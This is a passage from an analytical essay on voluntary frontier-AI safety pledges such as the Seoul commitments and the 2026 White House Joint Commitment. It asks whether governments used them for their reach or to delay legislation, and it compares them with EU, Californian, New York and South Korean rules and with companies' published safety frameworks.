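This is probably partly right, but the companies have repeatedly signed texts written in the expectation that a law would follow. The American companies that made voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023 intended them to remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. The six companies that signed the Joint Commitment in September 2026 accepted that it may make sense, over time, to turn its measures into "laws and regulations". A company that signed such a text can still lobby against every bill that would carry it out, but it can hardly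 claim that a law would break the agreement.

### What Washington did with companies at home

If governments preferred pledges for their reach, one would expect them to use pledges for companies abroad and legislate where all the companies are at home. The United States is the obvious test, because it has twice brokered a safety pledge among companies that Congress could bind directly.

The Biden administration announced the earlier of these pledges on 21 July 2023, ten months before Seoul. The first seven companies, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, were all American, though eight more joined that September, including Cohere from Canada and Stability AI from Britain. The original seven promised most of the practices that the Seoul signatories later affirmed, such as red-teaming and guarding unreleased weights. They also promised research on the social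 risks of AI and work on problems such as disease and climate change.

The White House chose a pledge when a single statute could have covered every company involved, which seems to count against reach as the explanation. But a president can't pass a statute, and in 2023 Republicans controlled the House of Representatives. Joe Biden's administration said it would pursue bipartisan legislation. In October 2023 it issued an order under an emergency production law that made developers of the largest models report their training runs and safety tests to the government. Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The Biden administration probably wouldn't have taken these steps if it had only been looking for an excuse to avoid binding rules.

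The lack of a statute in the 2023 case is weak evidence of anybody's motive, because Congress passes few laws of any kind. To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose an observer starts with even odds on whether the government wanted binding rules at home. She thinks the chance of ending up without a statute was 60% if the government wanted one, because of gridlock, and 95% if it didn't. Learning that there was no statute raises her probability that the government never wanted one from 50% to about 61%.

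The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities is a clearer example. Trump and the heads or senior officers of six companies signed it on 29 September 2026, after a lunch at the White House. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

The document has two names. Duball uses the title above, while Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Both accounts give the same date, six companies and four points, so this is evidently one pledge. The second name comes from Trump's preferred term for all AI. He also signed an executive order that day to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), but that order is separate and puts no safety duties on the companies.

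Mascellino explains the four points. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have internal controls that monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking into systems. An internal team should check that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board should receive reports from all these people and make sure the company acts on them.

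This is firmer on outside checking than the Seoul text, which lets companies involve independent evaluators "as appropriate". But it is weaker on the most important decision, because none of the four points requires a company to set a threshold or to hold back a model that crosses one. The outside auditor also reports to the company's own board.

The September text had no dates, but the companies agreed some with the government's AI task force on 3 December 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies promise only to "aim" to have the board committee meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement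 in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Nobody has announced a penalty for missing these commitments. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse describes the deadlines as binding but says it is unknown what, if anything, would happen to a company that missed them. Trump called the pledge "morally binding".

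Gridlock could again explain why there was a pledge and no statute, but this time the president didn't want a statute. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, told reporters after the meeting that technology had overtaken an earlier House task force's legislative proposals and that consensus was hard to reach. But Duball reports that Trump continues to oppose federal legislation, and on the morning of the signing he promised never to stifle the technology's growth. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president openly praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

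The observer started with even odds. If she thinks a president who wanted binding rules at home would speak and act like this 5% of the time, and one who didn't would do so half the time, her confidence that this president doesn't want them rises to about 91%. The exact numbers are debatable, but the direction is hard to dispute, because the American government chose a pledge and said it preferred one even though every company was at home.

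The origin of the text also suggests that reach is an excuse. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, reportedly pitched the idea at a state dinner for the Chinese president and then drafted the accord himself (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) also traces it to a conversation that included him. A government that wanted the strictest rules it could impose would not usually ask one of the companies to write them.

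Microsoft and Amazon came to the White House but did not sign the Joint Commitment. Both had signed the Seoul commitments, as had IBM, Inflection AI and Magic, so only six of the eleven American signatories from Seoul are in the Joint Commitment. The pledge therefore missed five companies in its own country that a federal law could have covered without their consent, even though people usually present reach as an advantage of pledges over laws.

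People can like the Joint Commitment for reasons unrelated to borders. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation. The signatories disagree with some of its admirers about how far it goes. In Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic calls the pact only "a start", whereas David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, treats it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

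### What full compliance would show

By February 2027 the White House may well be able to announce that all six companies met every deadline. Defenders of pledges could then argue that a law is unnecessary because the companies kept their word.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom answered a very similar argument in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). Several scholars of international law had noticed that states keep most of their treaties even though punishment is rare, and had concluded that enforcement matters less than people think. They blamed most violations on vague wording or a lack of money and staff. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that the compliance record could not support their conclusion about enforcement, because states choose which treaties to sign and can limit themselves to undemanding ones, which hardly need enforcing.

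They proposed looking at an agreement's depth, meaning how far it makes its members depart from what they would have done without it. An invented example shows how poor a measure of depth compliance can be. Six companies each test new models for four weeks before release. If they pledge to test for four weeks, all six comply and nothing changes. If they pledge twelve weeks and each stops at eight, none of them complies, but they all test for twice as long as before.

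Downs and his co-authors also argued that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement, because the temptation to cheat usually grows with the sacrifice. Suppose breaking a pledge costs a company $50 million in lost reputation. That is enough to make it keep a promise to delay a release by a week at a cost of $10 million, but not a promise to delay for three months at a cost of $400 million. An outsider who saw the company keep many one-week promises would therefore learn almost nothing about whether it would keep a three-month one.

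So far, the Joint Commitment looks shallow by this measure. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, Associated Press, 2026) notes that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form, or had previously promised to. Forming a team and hiring an auditor by the end of December require a budget and a contract. A much better test would be whether a company held back a profitable model after an auditor reported that its controls did not work, and released it only once they did.

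The same caution applies to the Seoul commitments. All seven companies from the July 2023 announcement later signed them, so a perfect record on the practices those companies had already promised the White House would not show whether Seoul changed anything.

### Whether later pledges kept Seoul's reach

A government that valued pledges for their reach would presumably seek the same reach in new ones. Three later pledges involving leading AI developers suggest that reach was either a low priority or very hard to repeat.

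| Pledge | Companies that took part | Chinese companies | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Twenty by February 2025, from six countries | Zhipu, then MiniMax and 01.AI | Thresholds, a promise to stop, published frameworks |
| New Delhi commitments, February 2026 | American and Indian developers among them | Apparently none | Data on how people use AI, testing in more languages |
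| Joint Commitment, September 2026 | Six, all American | None | Internal controls, outside audit, board oversight |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Google DeepMind, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and others | None named | Ten broad principles |

The New Delhi commitments came out of the AI Impact Summit, the successor to the meetings at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris. Leading American developers and Indian ones such as Sarvam AI and BharatGen voluntarily promised to share anonymised statistics on how people use AI, so that governments could make better policy on jobs and skills. They also promised to improve the testing of models across languages and cultures.

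Both promises are useful, especially for countries whose languages AI companies have neglected, but neither addresses severe risk. A company could keep both and still release a model that helped a novice build a weapon. No Chinese developer appears to have joined. The summit fell in the same week as Lunar New Year, which probably made joining harder, so the Chinese absence is weaker evidence of the organisers' priorities than it would otherwise be.

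The Dumfries House Principles began in September 2026, when King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House, a country house in Scotland. Over the following months, the Ditchley Foundation, a charity that hosts private policy discussions, turned the conversation into ten principles. It published them on 4 December, when the king held a reception at Buckingham Palace.

Under the principles, AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and humans must always remain in control of it. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) adds that developers must address the technology's unintended consequences, including possible existential risks. Other principles concern the environment, fulfilling work, and a fair division of AI's benefits and burdens. It is hard to say what an inspector would have to find to prove that a company had broken one of these principles.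 Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) states that the aim is not to prescribe a regulatory system.

It is not even clear that anyone signed. LaCasse, relying on the BBC, calls the companies signatories, but the foundation's announcement refers to people who "contributed to the development" of the principles, including participants from the companies in the table. It also mentions unnamed "other major technology companies", which could conceivably include a Chinese one. This seems unlikely, since the foundation would have had good reason to advertise it. Chinese participants had joined a discussion that the foundation helped to organise before the Bletchley summit in 2023, and it proudly mentions that in its announcement.

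None of this proves that the British and South Korean ministers of 2024 were insincere. India, the White House and the king brokered the later pledges, and each had different aims. Chinese companies had also made promises through their own industry body by then, so some of Seoul's reach may have continued through parallel pledges. But the Seoul pledge's reach can't be used to defend the newer pledges. Congress could pass a law covering every company in the Joint Commitment, so reach doesn't explain why the commitment isn't a law.

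### Which governments can give the reason honestly

Critics who call reach an excuse therefore have to say which government they mean. Reach may have been a sincere reason for the two governments that brokered the Seoul commitments, because neither could have legislated effectively for most of the companies that signed.

Britain is home to none of these companies and would have risked losing their models if it had set conditions on sales, so it was natural for its government to ask for promises instead. Recent events fit this reading. ABC News reports that Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that he wants a global agreement on AI ready for world leaders at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. The home countries of all the Seoul signatories except the United Arab Emirates belong to the G20, so such an agreement could in principle cover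 eighteen of the twenty companies. A government that liked pledges only because they kept regulation away would have little reason to pursue this, although announcing a plan for an agreement is much easier than getting one.

Even if Britain sincerely wanted the pledge for its reach, that doesn't explain why it hasn't also passed a law. No one has identified a company that would have refused to sign the Seoul commitments because Britain regulated its own market. The government promised an AI bill, but it has still not become law.

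South Korea has a better record, and has acted as a government would if it cared about reach. It brokered a pledge for companies around the world and passed a law, in force since January 2026, that applies to Korean companies.

Reach does not justify relying on pledges in the United States, since Congress can bind the eleven American signatories whenever it has the votes and the president's signature. The Trump administration has not used reach as its main defense of the Joint Commitment. Trump talked about growth and about how hard it is for outsiders to get into such complex models. Reach explains the American choice less well than political credit for a signing ceremony or fear of losing a race in which, Trump said that day, there would be no "second place". Reach becomes an excuse in Washington when somebody argues against a federal bill on the grounds that only a global pledge can cover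 Zhipu, because passing the bill would leave Zhipu's pledge unchanged.

American politics may soon provide another test. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. LaCasse reports that industry figures are already pitching legislation to the new members, including a plan from Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates for a standalone AI regulator. A bill could require American frontier developers to do the four things that six of them have already promised. It would also cover Microsoft and Amazon, and would not need the consent of any foreign company or government.

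## The case that pledges are a first draft of law

A federal bill of that kind would turn a pledge into a statute, and some people who welcomed the Seoul commitments hoped for something like this. In their view, companies try out the rules first, and legislatures then make the ones that work compulsory.

### What Seoul's supporters expected to follow

Several outside experts in the UK government's press release treated the commitments as a beginning. Bengio wanted other regulatory measures alongside them. Dan Hendrycks, then safety adviser to xAI, wrote that agreement on basic standards among the major companies "helps lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation". Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto called the commitments a step towards effective regulation, partly because governments could not see enough of what developers were doing to assess the risks. Garfinkel expected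 them to speed up shared standards and support informed policymaking.

These are different claims. Bengio's holds whether or not the pledge helps anyone write a law. Garfinkel's would still hold if well-informed governments decided not to legislate. Hendrycks's claim that the pledge would make domestic laws easier to pass is the one that later events can test.

### From a pledge to a statute

*From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), reports that shortly before the Bletchley summit Sunak said the public should not rely on AI companies "marking their own homework", but also asked how a government could write laws for something it did not yet fully understand. Pledges can help a government learn enough to legislate. Companies promise to publish safety frameworks, officials learn from them which tests and safeguards exist, and a legislature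 then requires the better ones of every company. A company that has already published a threshold would also find it hard to argue to legislators that nobody knows how to write one.

One study suggests how much a legislature could learn from these pledges. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and the median was 18%. But a company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 51%. A law could therefore require nearly three times what the median company had promised, using only commitments that at least one company had already put in writing.

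The gap was widest on governance (who takes decisions inside the company and who checks them), where the median score was 20% and the best available practice came to 75%. On analysing risks and setting limits for them, the figures were 17% and 28%, so legislators would find much less to copy. Although these scores measure what companies wrote rather than what they did, and a promise that suits one company may be expensive or useless at another, they provide roughly the information that Sunak lacked.

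Ritchie and colleagues write that the Seoul commitments drew inspiration from frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. The pledge probably spread the practice, since METR had counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025. But its influence on law is hard to trace, because a statute that borrowed directly from Anthropic's framework would look much like one that borrowed from the Seoul text.

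### Seoul's terms in three sets of rules

Three later texts cover much the same ground as the Seoul commitments. In July 2025, the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which has a chapter on safety and security. California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, that September. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and, in March 2026, a heavily amended version that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

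| | Seoul commitments | EU code | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Company sets them, using any measure | Company sets measurable tiers based on what models can do | Company describes how it sets them | As in California |
| Safeguards | Company explains how it will keep risks below thresholds | Safeguards must withstand attempts to defeat them | Company describes its safeguards and must follow its framework | As in California |
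| Publication | Safety framework, with exceptions | Full documents to the regulator, public summaries only if necessary | Framework, plus a report on each new model | As in California |
| Promise not to deploy | Yes, judged against the company's own thresholds | Yes, judged against the company's own criteria | No | No |
| Incident reports | None | Within 2 to 15 days | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
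| Whistleblowers | Nothing | Non-retaliation, as an example of good practice | Legal protection | Nothing specific to AI |
| Penalties | None | Fines under the AI Act | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

The EU code is the closest to the Seoul pledges and the most demanding. It is voluntary, but it offers companies a way to comply with compulsory duties in the AI Act, which allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, calls it the world's first major effort to turn high-level AI safety principles into enforceable measures, but adds that its success depends on whether the EU has the will and the staff to enforce it.

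A company can satisfy the Seoul text with almost any kind of threshold. A company that signs the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* must define measurable tiers of risk based on what its models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. It must also leave a safety margin in case its tests missed something or its safeguards fail. Seoul's signatories agreed to monitor how close a model was to a threshold, while the chapter requires a company to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached, and to explain the estimate.

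The code also gives the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, a right to read the documents. The company sends the office its unredacted framework within five business days of approving it. A report on each new model is normally due by the time the model goes on sale. If the company learns that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, it has two days to report this, or ten days for a death.

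The code's publication requirements are weaker than the Seoul commitments. Signatories in Seoul promised to publish a framework, whereas the code requires published summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks. The code is also weak on whistleblowers, because it mentions not retaliating against employees who take concerns to the authorities only as one example of a healthy risk culture. The experts who chaired the drafting evidently saw this problem, because they urged the AI Office to open its own channel for whistleblowers.

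California law requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how they approach thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of unreleased weights (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of these topics also appear in the Seoul text. The law adds a report with each new model, regular summaries to the state government of the risks from models a company uses internally, a ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and protection for employees who report dangers.

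SB 53 also avoids the loophole that Seoul's definition of frontier AI leaves for companies that trail the leaders. Its definition covers any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A computing threshold is easier to apply, but it can go out of date as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power. The state's technology department must therefore recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the definitions.

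New York then copied much of California's law. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two statutes, finds that the amended RAISE Act adopts California's framework requirements and its definition of catastrophic risk, and defines a frontier model in almost the same words. New York set a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and higher fines for repeat violations, and created an office in the state's financial regulator that can write further rules. But the amendments removed the original Act's protection for whistleblowers, who are protected in California.

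### What the drafters said they were building on

Similar wording in a pledge and a law can come from a shared earlier source, so the drafters' own explanations are better evidence. In the findings at the start of SB 53, according to AGORA's copy, the California legislature wrote that the major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public, so the state needed mandatory and standardised reporting. New York's legislators repeated the finding almost verbatim in *S. 8828*, the bill that amended the RAISE Act.

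This is almost exactly the process Hendrycks had in mind. The legislators treated the voluntary frameworks as proof that companies could do the work, and the gaps in those frameworks as the reason to require it. The law would have looked like an experiment if no company had published a framework, and unnecessary if every company had published a good one.

Neither state mentions Seoul in that finding. The legislators credit the companies' practice, which began before the summit. But only three frameworks existed then, and it would have been hard to call publishing them an industry best practice. Judging by the timing, Seoul probably helped make the finding true, though the drafters did not say so.

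The EU's case is weaker in one respect, because the law came first. The European Parliament passed the AI Act in March 2024, two months before the summit, and the act already included duties for the most advanced models. The pledge could only have influenced the code that later filled in the details, and the code's recitals don't name Seoul either. Bengio connects the pledge and the code. He wrote that regulation would have to accompany the pledge, and within fourteen months he had helped draft the code's safety chapter as one of its three chairs, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025).

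### The clause that American legislators dropped

The EU code retains the promise to stop that companies made in Seoul. Under the code, a company may proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. The company still decides whether the risks are acceptable, but it has to justify its decision in a report that the AI Office can read. The recall requirement is new, since the Seoul signatories said nothing about taking back a model already in use.

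Neither American law contains the promise, although legislators in both states had tried to go further. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that the law he signed the following year is narrower than earlier proposals, which would have required outside audits and a "kill switch" for some models.

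New York went further still, because the Act that Hochul signed in December 2025 included a ban on unreasonably risky models. She signed on condition that legislators amend it, and Axios had already reported in *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025), citing a person familiar with the negotiations, that the ban was gone. The amendments also removed an annual independent audit and cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to a conflict between pressure from the technology industry and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules.

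The industry opposed a ban on something its leading companies had promised not to do, but a company could sincerely accept the Seoul pledge and still fear New York's ban. A Seoul signatory judges its model against a threshold it chose itself, whereas a court would ultimately decide whether a risk was unreasonable under New York's ban. The episode does suggest that companies agreed to stop partly because they would be the ones deciding when.

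The promise can still enter American law indirectly, because both states fine a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve published frameworks, and conditions for halting development in eight. If a company's framework rules out releasing a model that gives a novice serious help in making a pathogen, and the company releases one anyway, California's attorney general can sue, which no official could have done under the Seoul text alone.

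But the same company could delete the condition first. Both states let a developer change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, much like the Seoul provision that approaches "may evolve". The law makes the promise binding only while the company keeps it in the document, so a cautious lawyer now has a reason to advise removing it, or at least making it vaguer.

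Much of the language is already vague. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and that some had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. They add that it is still legally unclear what would violate a framework under SB 53. The $1 million fine is also small. It is about 0.2% of a year's sales for the smallest company subject to it, with revenue just over $500 million, and it would not deter a company that stood to lose hundreds of millions by waiting.

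So far, American legislators have made compulsory the parts of the pledge that companies found easiest to accept. New York's experience also shows a danger in drafting laws this way. Once California had a statute that matched what companies were already doing, New York's governor had an obvious text to fall back on when the industry objected to a stronger bill.

### Britain and South Korea after the summit

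Britain collected the pledges and seemed likely to be among the first to build on them. In February 2024, before Seoul, the Conservative government said it expected every country to eventually want mandatory rules for the most capable models. Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that month, which sets out a new government's legislative plans, repeated the aim in softer words.

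Ritchie and colleagues report that Peter Kyle, who had demanded binding requirements in opposition, became technology secretary and spoke of showing humility towards companies that outspent the British state on innovation. In January 2025 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, wrote that Britain would "test AI long before we regulate". The paper suggests that ministers feared losing overseas investment, especially from the United States. It doesn't suggest that they thought the Seoul commitments had made a law unnecessary.

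As of December 2026 there is still no such law, and Reynolds, the business secretary, opposes a legal requirement for independent testing before release. The clause on critical suppliers in the cyber security bill would not put the Seoul commitments into law either. The government had promised to legislate, but two and a half years after the summit it says Britain can't do so alone.

This is awkward for the first-draft view, because Britain has more to gain than most countries from turning pledges into law. Ritchie and colleagues point out that the British market is small enough for companies to leave if Britain demands things they don't already do. They therefore recommend a law aligned with the Seoul commitments and the EU's rules, with duties on safety, cybersecurity and transparency and a regulator to enforce them. A company that honours its pledge everywhere would have little reason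 to leave Britain over a law that required the same thing.

Turning pledges into law is probably the best use of their reach, because a small country can see from a widely signed pledge what it can require without driving companies away. But this works only to the extent that companies do what they signed. If they do, the law mainly protects against backsliding and covers companies that never signed. Companies that haven't kept the pledge would have to change their practices to comply, so they could again threaten to leave.

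South Korea, the other host, did pass a law, the AI Basic Act, in December 2024, seven months after the summit. It took effect in January 2026. Much of the act covers support for the industry, labels on AI-generated content and the use of AI in sensitive areas such as healthcare. Developers of systems trained with computing power above a set level must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life, prepare to handle safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry.

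Those duties resemble the first part of the Seoul text, but the Act does not require companies to publish thresholds or to stop if they can't meet them. The ministry can investigate a company and order it to correct a violation. For a company the size of Samsung, those orders matter far more than the maximum fine of 30 million won, roughly $20,000. The government also announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose any fines.

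Korean legislators had been working on AI bills for several years before the summit, so the seven-month gap between the summit and the statute doesn't show that one led to the other, only that hosting the summit did not stop them. Britain co-hosted the summit and announced the same pledge but has no AI statute, so the pledge alone cannot explain South Korea's.

### Preparation or delay

A pledge can help prepare a law but also delay it, and the delay is sometimes worth accepting. The earlier invented example can help show how long a delay would be acceptable. In that example, the pledge alone achieved 1.5 units of improvement across the twenty signatories, an American law alone achieved 4.4, and the two together achieved about 5.1. If these are yearly figures over five years, and without the pledge Congress would have passed the law after two years, the law would operate for three years and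 achieve 13.2 units.

If companies sign the pledge at the start and this delays the law by one year, the total is 14.7 (three years at 1.5 and two years at 5.1), so the pledge was worth the delay. With a two-year delay, the total falls to 11.1, and everybody would have been better off without the pledge. The break-even point is a delay of about seventeen months. It could be longer if the pledge improved the law's drafting, or shorter if the pledge changed companies' conduct less.

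Nobody can observe that delay directly, because it depends on when a law would have passed without the pledge. How politicians use a pledge gives indirect evidence. California's legislators cited the voluntary frameworks, and the gaps in them, as grounds for compulsory reporting, as one would expect if the pledges were preparing the way for a law. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology department about mandatory commitments in 2024, the department pointed to the voluntary ones. That response would fit a pledge that was being used as a substitute for a law.

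Another sign is whether the pledge states what should replace it. In the White House pledge of July 2023, the companies said they intended their commitments to last only until regulation took over. The Seoul text has no such provision, so British ministers could delay the law they had separately promised without breaching the pledge.

The political will to legislate on AI seems to have come and gone for reasons other than the Seoul pledges, so they shouldn't get too much credit or blame. California legislators introduced SB 1047, a bill to regulate frontier AI, in February 2024, three months before the summit. The EU had already passed its AI Act, and South Korea already had bills. In Britain, Labour promised binding rules after the companies had signed, and its resolve weakened later, as Donald Trump returned to office and ministers looked to AI for economic growth.

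The pledge seems to have influenced the content of the laws more than whether they passed. It helped make thresholds and published frameworks normal, so legislatures could require them without inventing them. Even this is uncertain, because all these places legislated, or failed to, after the same summit, and there is no comparable group of countries where developers never signed anything.

The word "draft" also implies revision, and there has been little time to revise the American laws. New York's new office can add reporting requirements once the RAISE Act takes effect, and from January 2028 its annual reports must include any changes it recommends to the law. If New York later restores the audit or the ban on deployment, the first-draft view will look much stronger. Congress may override state AI laws before then. Cooley reported in March 2026 that the White House has urged it to do so.

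## What signatories did, country by country

The firms that signed in Seoul have had more than two years to keep their promises. The easiest promise to check is the one to publish safety frameworks by February 2025.

### Who published a framework

By late 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a safety policy, according to METR's list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The share that published one differs sharply by the country where the companies are based.

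| Headquarters | Signatories | Published | Companies that published | Companies that did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 9 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI |
| Canada | 1 | 1 | Cohere | none |
| United Arab Emirates | 2 | 1 | G42 | Technology Innovation Institute |
| South Korea | 2 | 1 | Naver | Samsung |
| France | 1 | 0 | none | Mistral |
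| China | 3 | 0 | none | Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI |
| **Total** | **20** | **12** | | |

In North America, ten of the twelve signatories published a framework. In the rest of the world, two of eight did.

The count seems to have stayed the same until at least mid-2026. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), a paper for a June 2026 conference, found that eight of the twenty had still not honoured the promise, including all three Chinese companies. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published twice a year by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, used evidence up to 3 June and found no framework from Mistral or from Zhipu, now called Z.ai.

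Two of the eight signatories not counted came close. IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices but did not address severe risks in a framework, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Counting both would raise the total to fourteen, but the regional gap would remain, with eleven of twelve signatories counted in North America and three of eight elsewhere.

Mistral may have a framework that the public can't see. It signed the EU code, under which signatories can submit a framework to the AI Office without publishing it, but in Seoul it promised to publish its framework.

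The regional gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If the twelve frameworks had been distributed at random among the twenty signatories, North American companies would have had ten or more of them only about 1.5% of the time. Nationality may explain the gap, but so may differences in wealth and in how advanced the companies' models are. The North American group includes the companies with the strongest models and most of the richest companies, and a company at the frontier has more staff to write a framework and more to put in it. Some of the other signatories probably had no frontier model to write about.

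### What the pledge can have caused

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted their frameworks before the Seoul summit, as Ritchie and colleagues point out, so the pledge cannot have caused those three of the twelve to exist. It might have contributed to the other nine, which came from six American firms (Amazon, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and xAI) and three firms based elsewhere (Cohere, G42 and Naver).

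The three early companies' head start doesn't explain the regional gap. Seven of the other nine North American signatories published a framework, compared with two of the eight signatories elsewhere.

The best evidence that the pledge had an effect is the timing of the frameworks. METR counted twelve in both March and December 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in a November update, also counted at least twelve and dated more than half of them to 2025. If these are the same twelve, at least seven appeared in the first three months of 2025, around the deadline of 10 February. If companies had published the nine new frameworks at an even pace over the nineteen months from the summit to December 2025, one or two would have appeared in those three months.

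The Seoul deadline almost certainly affected when companies published, since no law explains the rush in February 2025. The EU code and California's SB 53 both came later that year. Some companies were probably already preparing for the EU's rules, but those rules gave them no particular reason to publish in February.

It is harder to tell whether the companies would eventually have published their frameworks without the pledge. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish them (Governor of California, 2025), so for a company such as Meta or Microsoft the pledge may only have brought publication forward by about eleven months, from January 2026 to February 2025. The pledge would deserve more credit if California would not have passed the law without the voluntary frameworks as examples. That is possible, since its legislators cited them.

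Frameworks from 2026 are poor evidence that the Seoul pledge worked. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller versions as American and European legal deadlines approached. A company facing fines would have reason to improve its framework even without the pledge.

The deadline also seems to have stopped putting pressure on companies as soon as it passed. Eight signatories missed it, and METR's total did not rise between March and December 2025. The British government kept the late companies on its list, and each could see that the others had faced no consequences. This was roughly to be expected, since the pledge had no secretariat and no way to expel anyone.

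The argument from reach concerns companies outside the United States. Three of the nine non-American signatories published a framework. If publishing one counts as a change in conduct, and none of the three would have done so without Seoul, then signing changed the conduct of a third of these firms. That share is close to the quarter in the earlier invented example, but it is an upper limit unless the other six changed in ways outsiders could not see.

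### What the frameworks contain

A company can publish a framework and still leave out much of what it promised. The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, checked the original sixteen signatories nine days after the deadline and found that ten had not publicly met every part of the commitment. Yet ten of the sixteen are on METR's list of companies that have published frameworks, including Meta and xAI, which both fell short.

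The Midas Project also graded the companies. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. Six of the original sixteen have no framework on METR's list, which probably accounts for most of the F grades. The Midas Project criticised every company's risk thresholds as vague and incomplete, including OpenAI's and Microsoft's. It campaigns on corporate promises about AI and its grades are matters of opinion, but anyone can check whether a component is missing.

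METR checked each company's framework for nine elements, including capability thresholds, security for model weights, safeguards on deployed models, and conditions for halting deployment or development. The results can be used to compare the frameworks, but they are not grades. Six companies had all nine elements: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon had eight, Magic seven, xAI six, Naver and NVIDIA five each, and Cohere four.

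The three frameworks from outside the United States differ widely. The one from G42, an Emirati company, has as many of these elements as any American laboratory's. Naver set out conditions for halting deployment, but METR found no capability thresholds in its framework and no measures for securing weights. Cohere's framework has neither capability thresholds nor any condition for halting a model. METR notes that Cohere emphasises risks in particular fields of use, such as malware and discriminatory outputs. These are real problems for its business customers, but they are mostly not the risks the ministers in Seoul had in mind.

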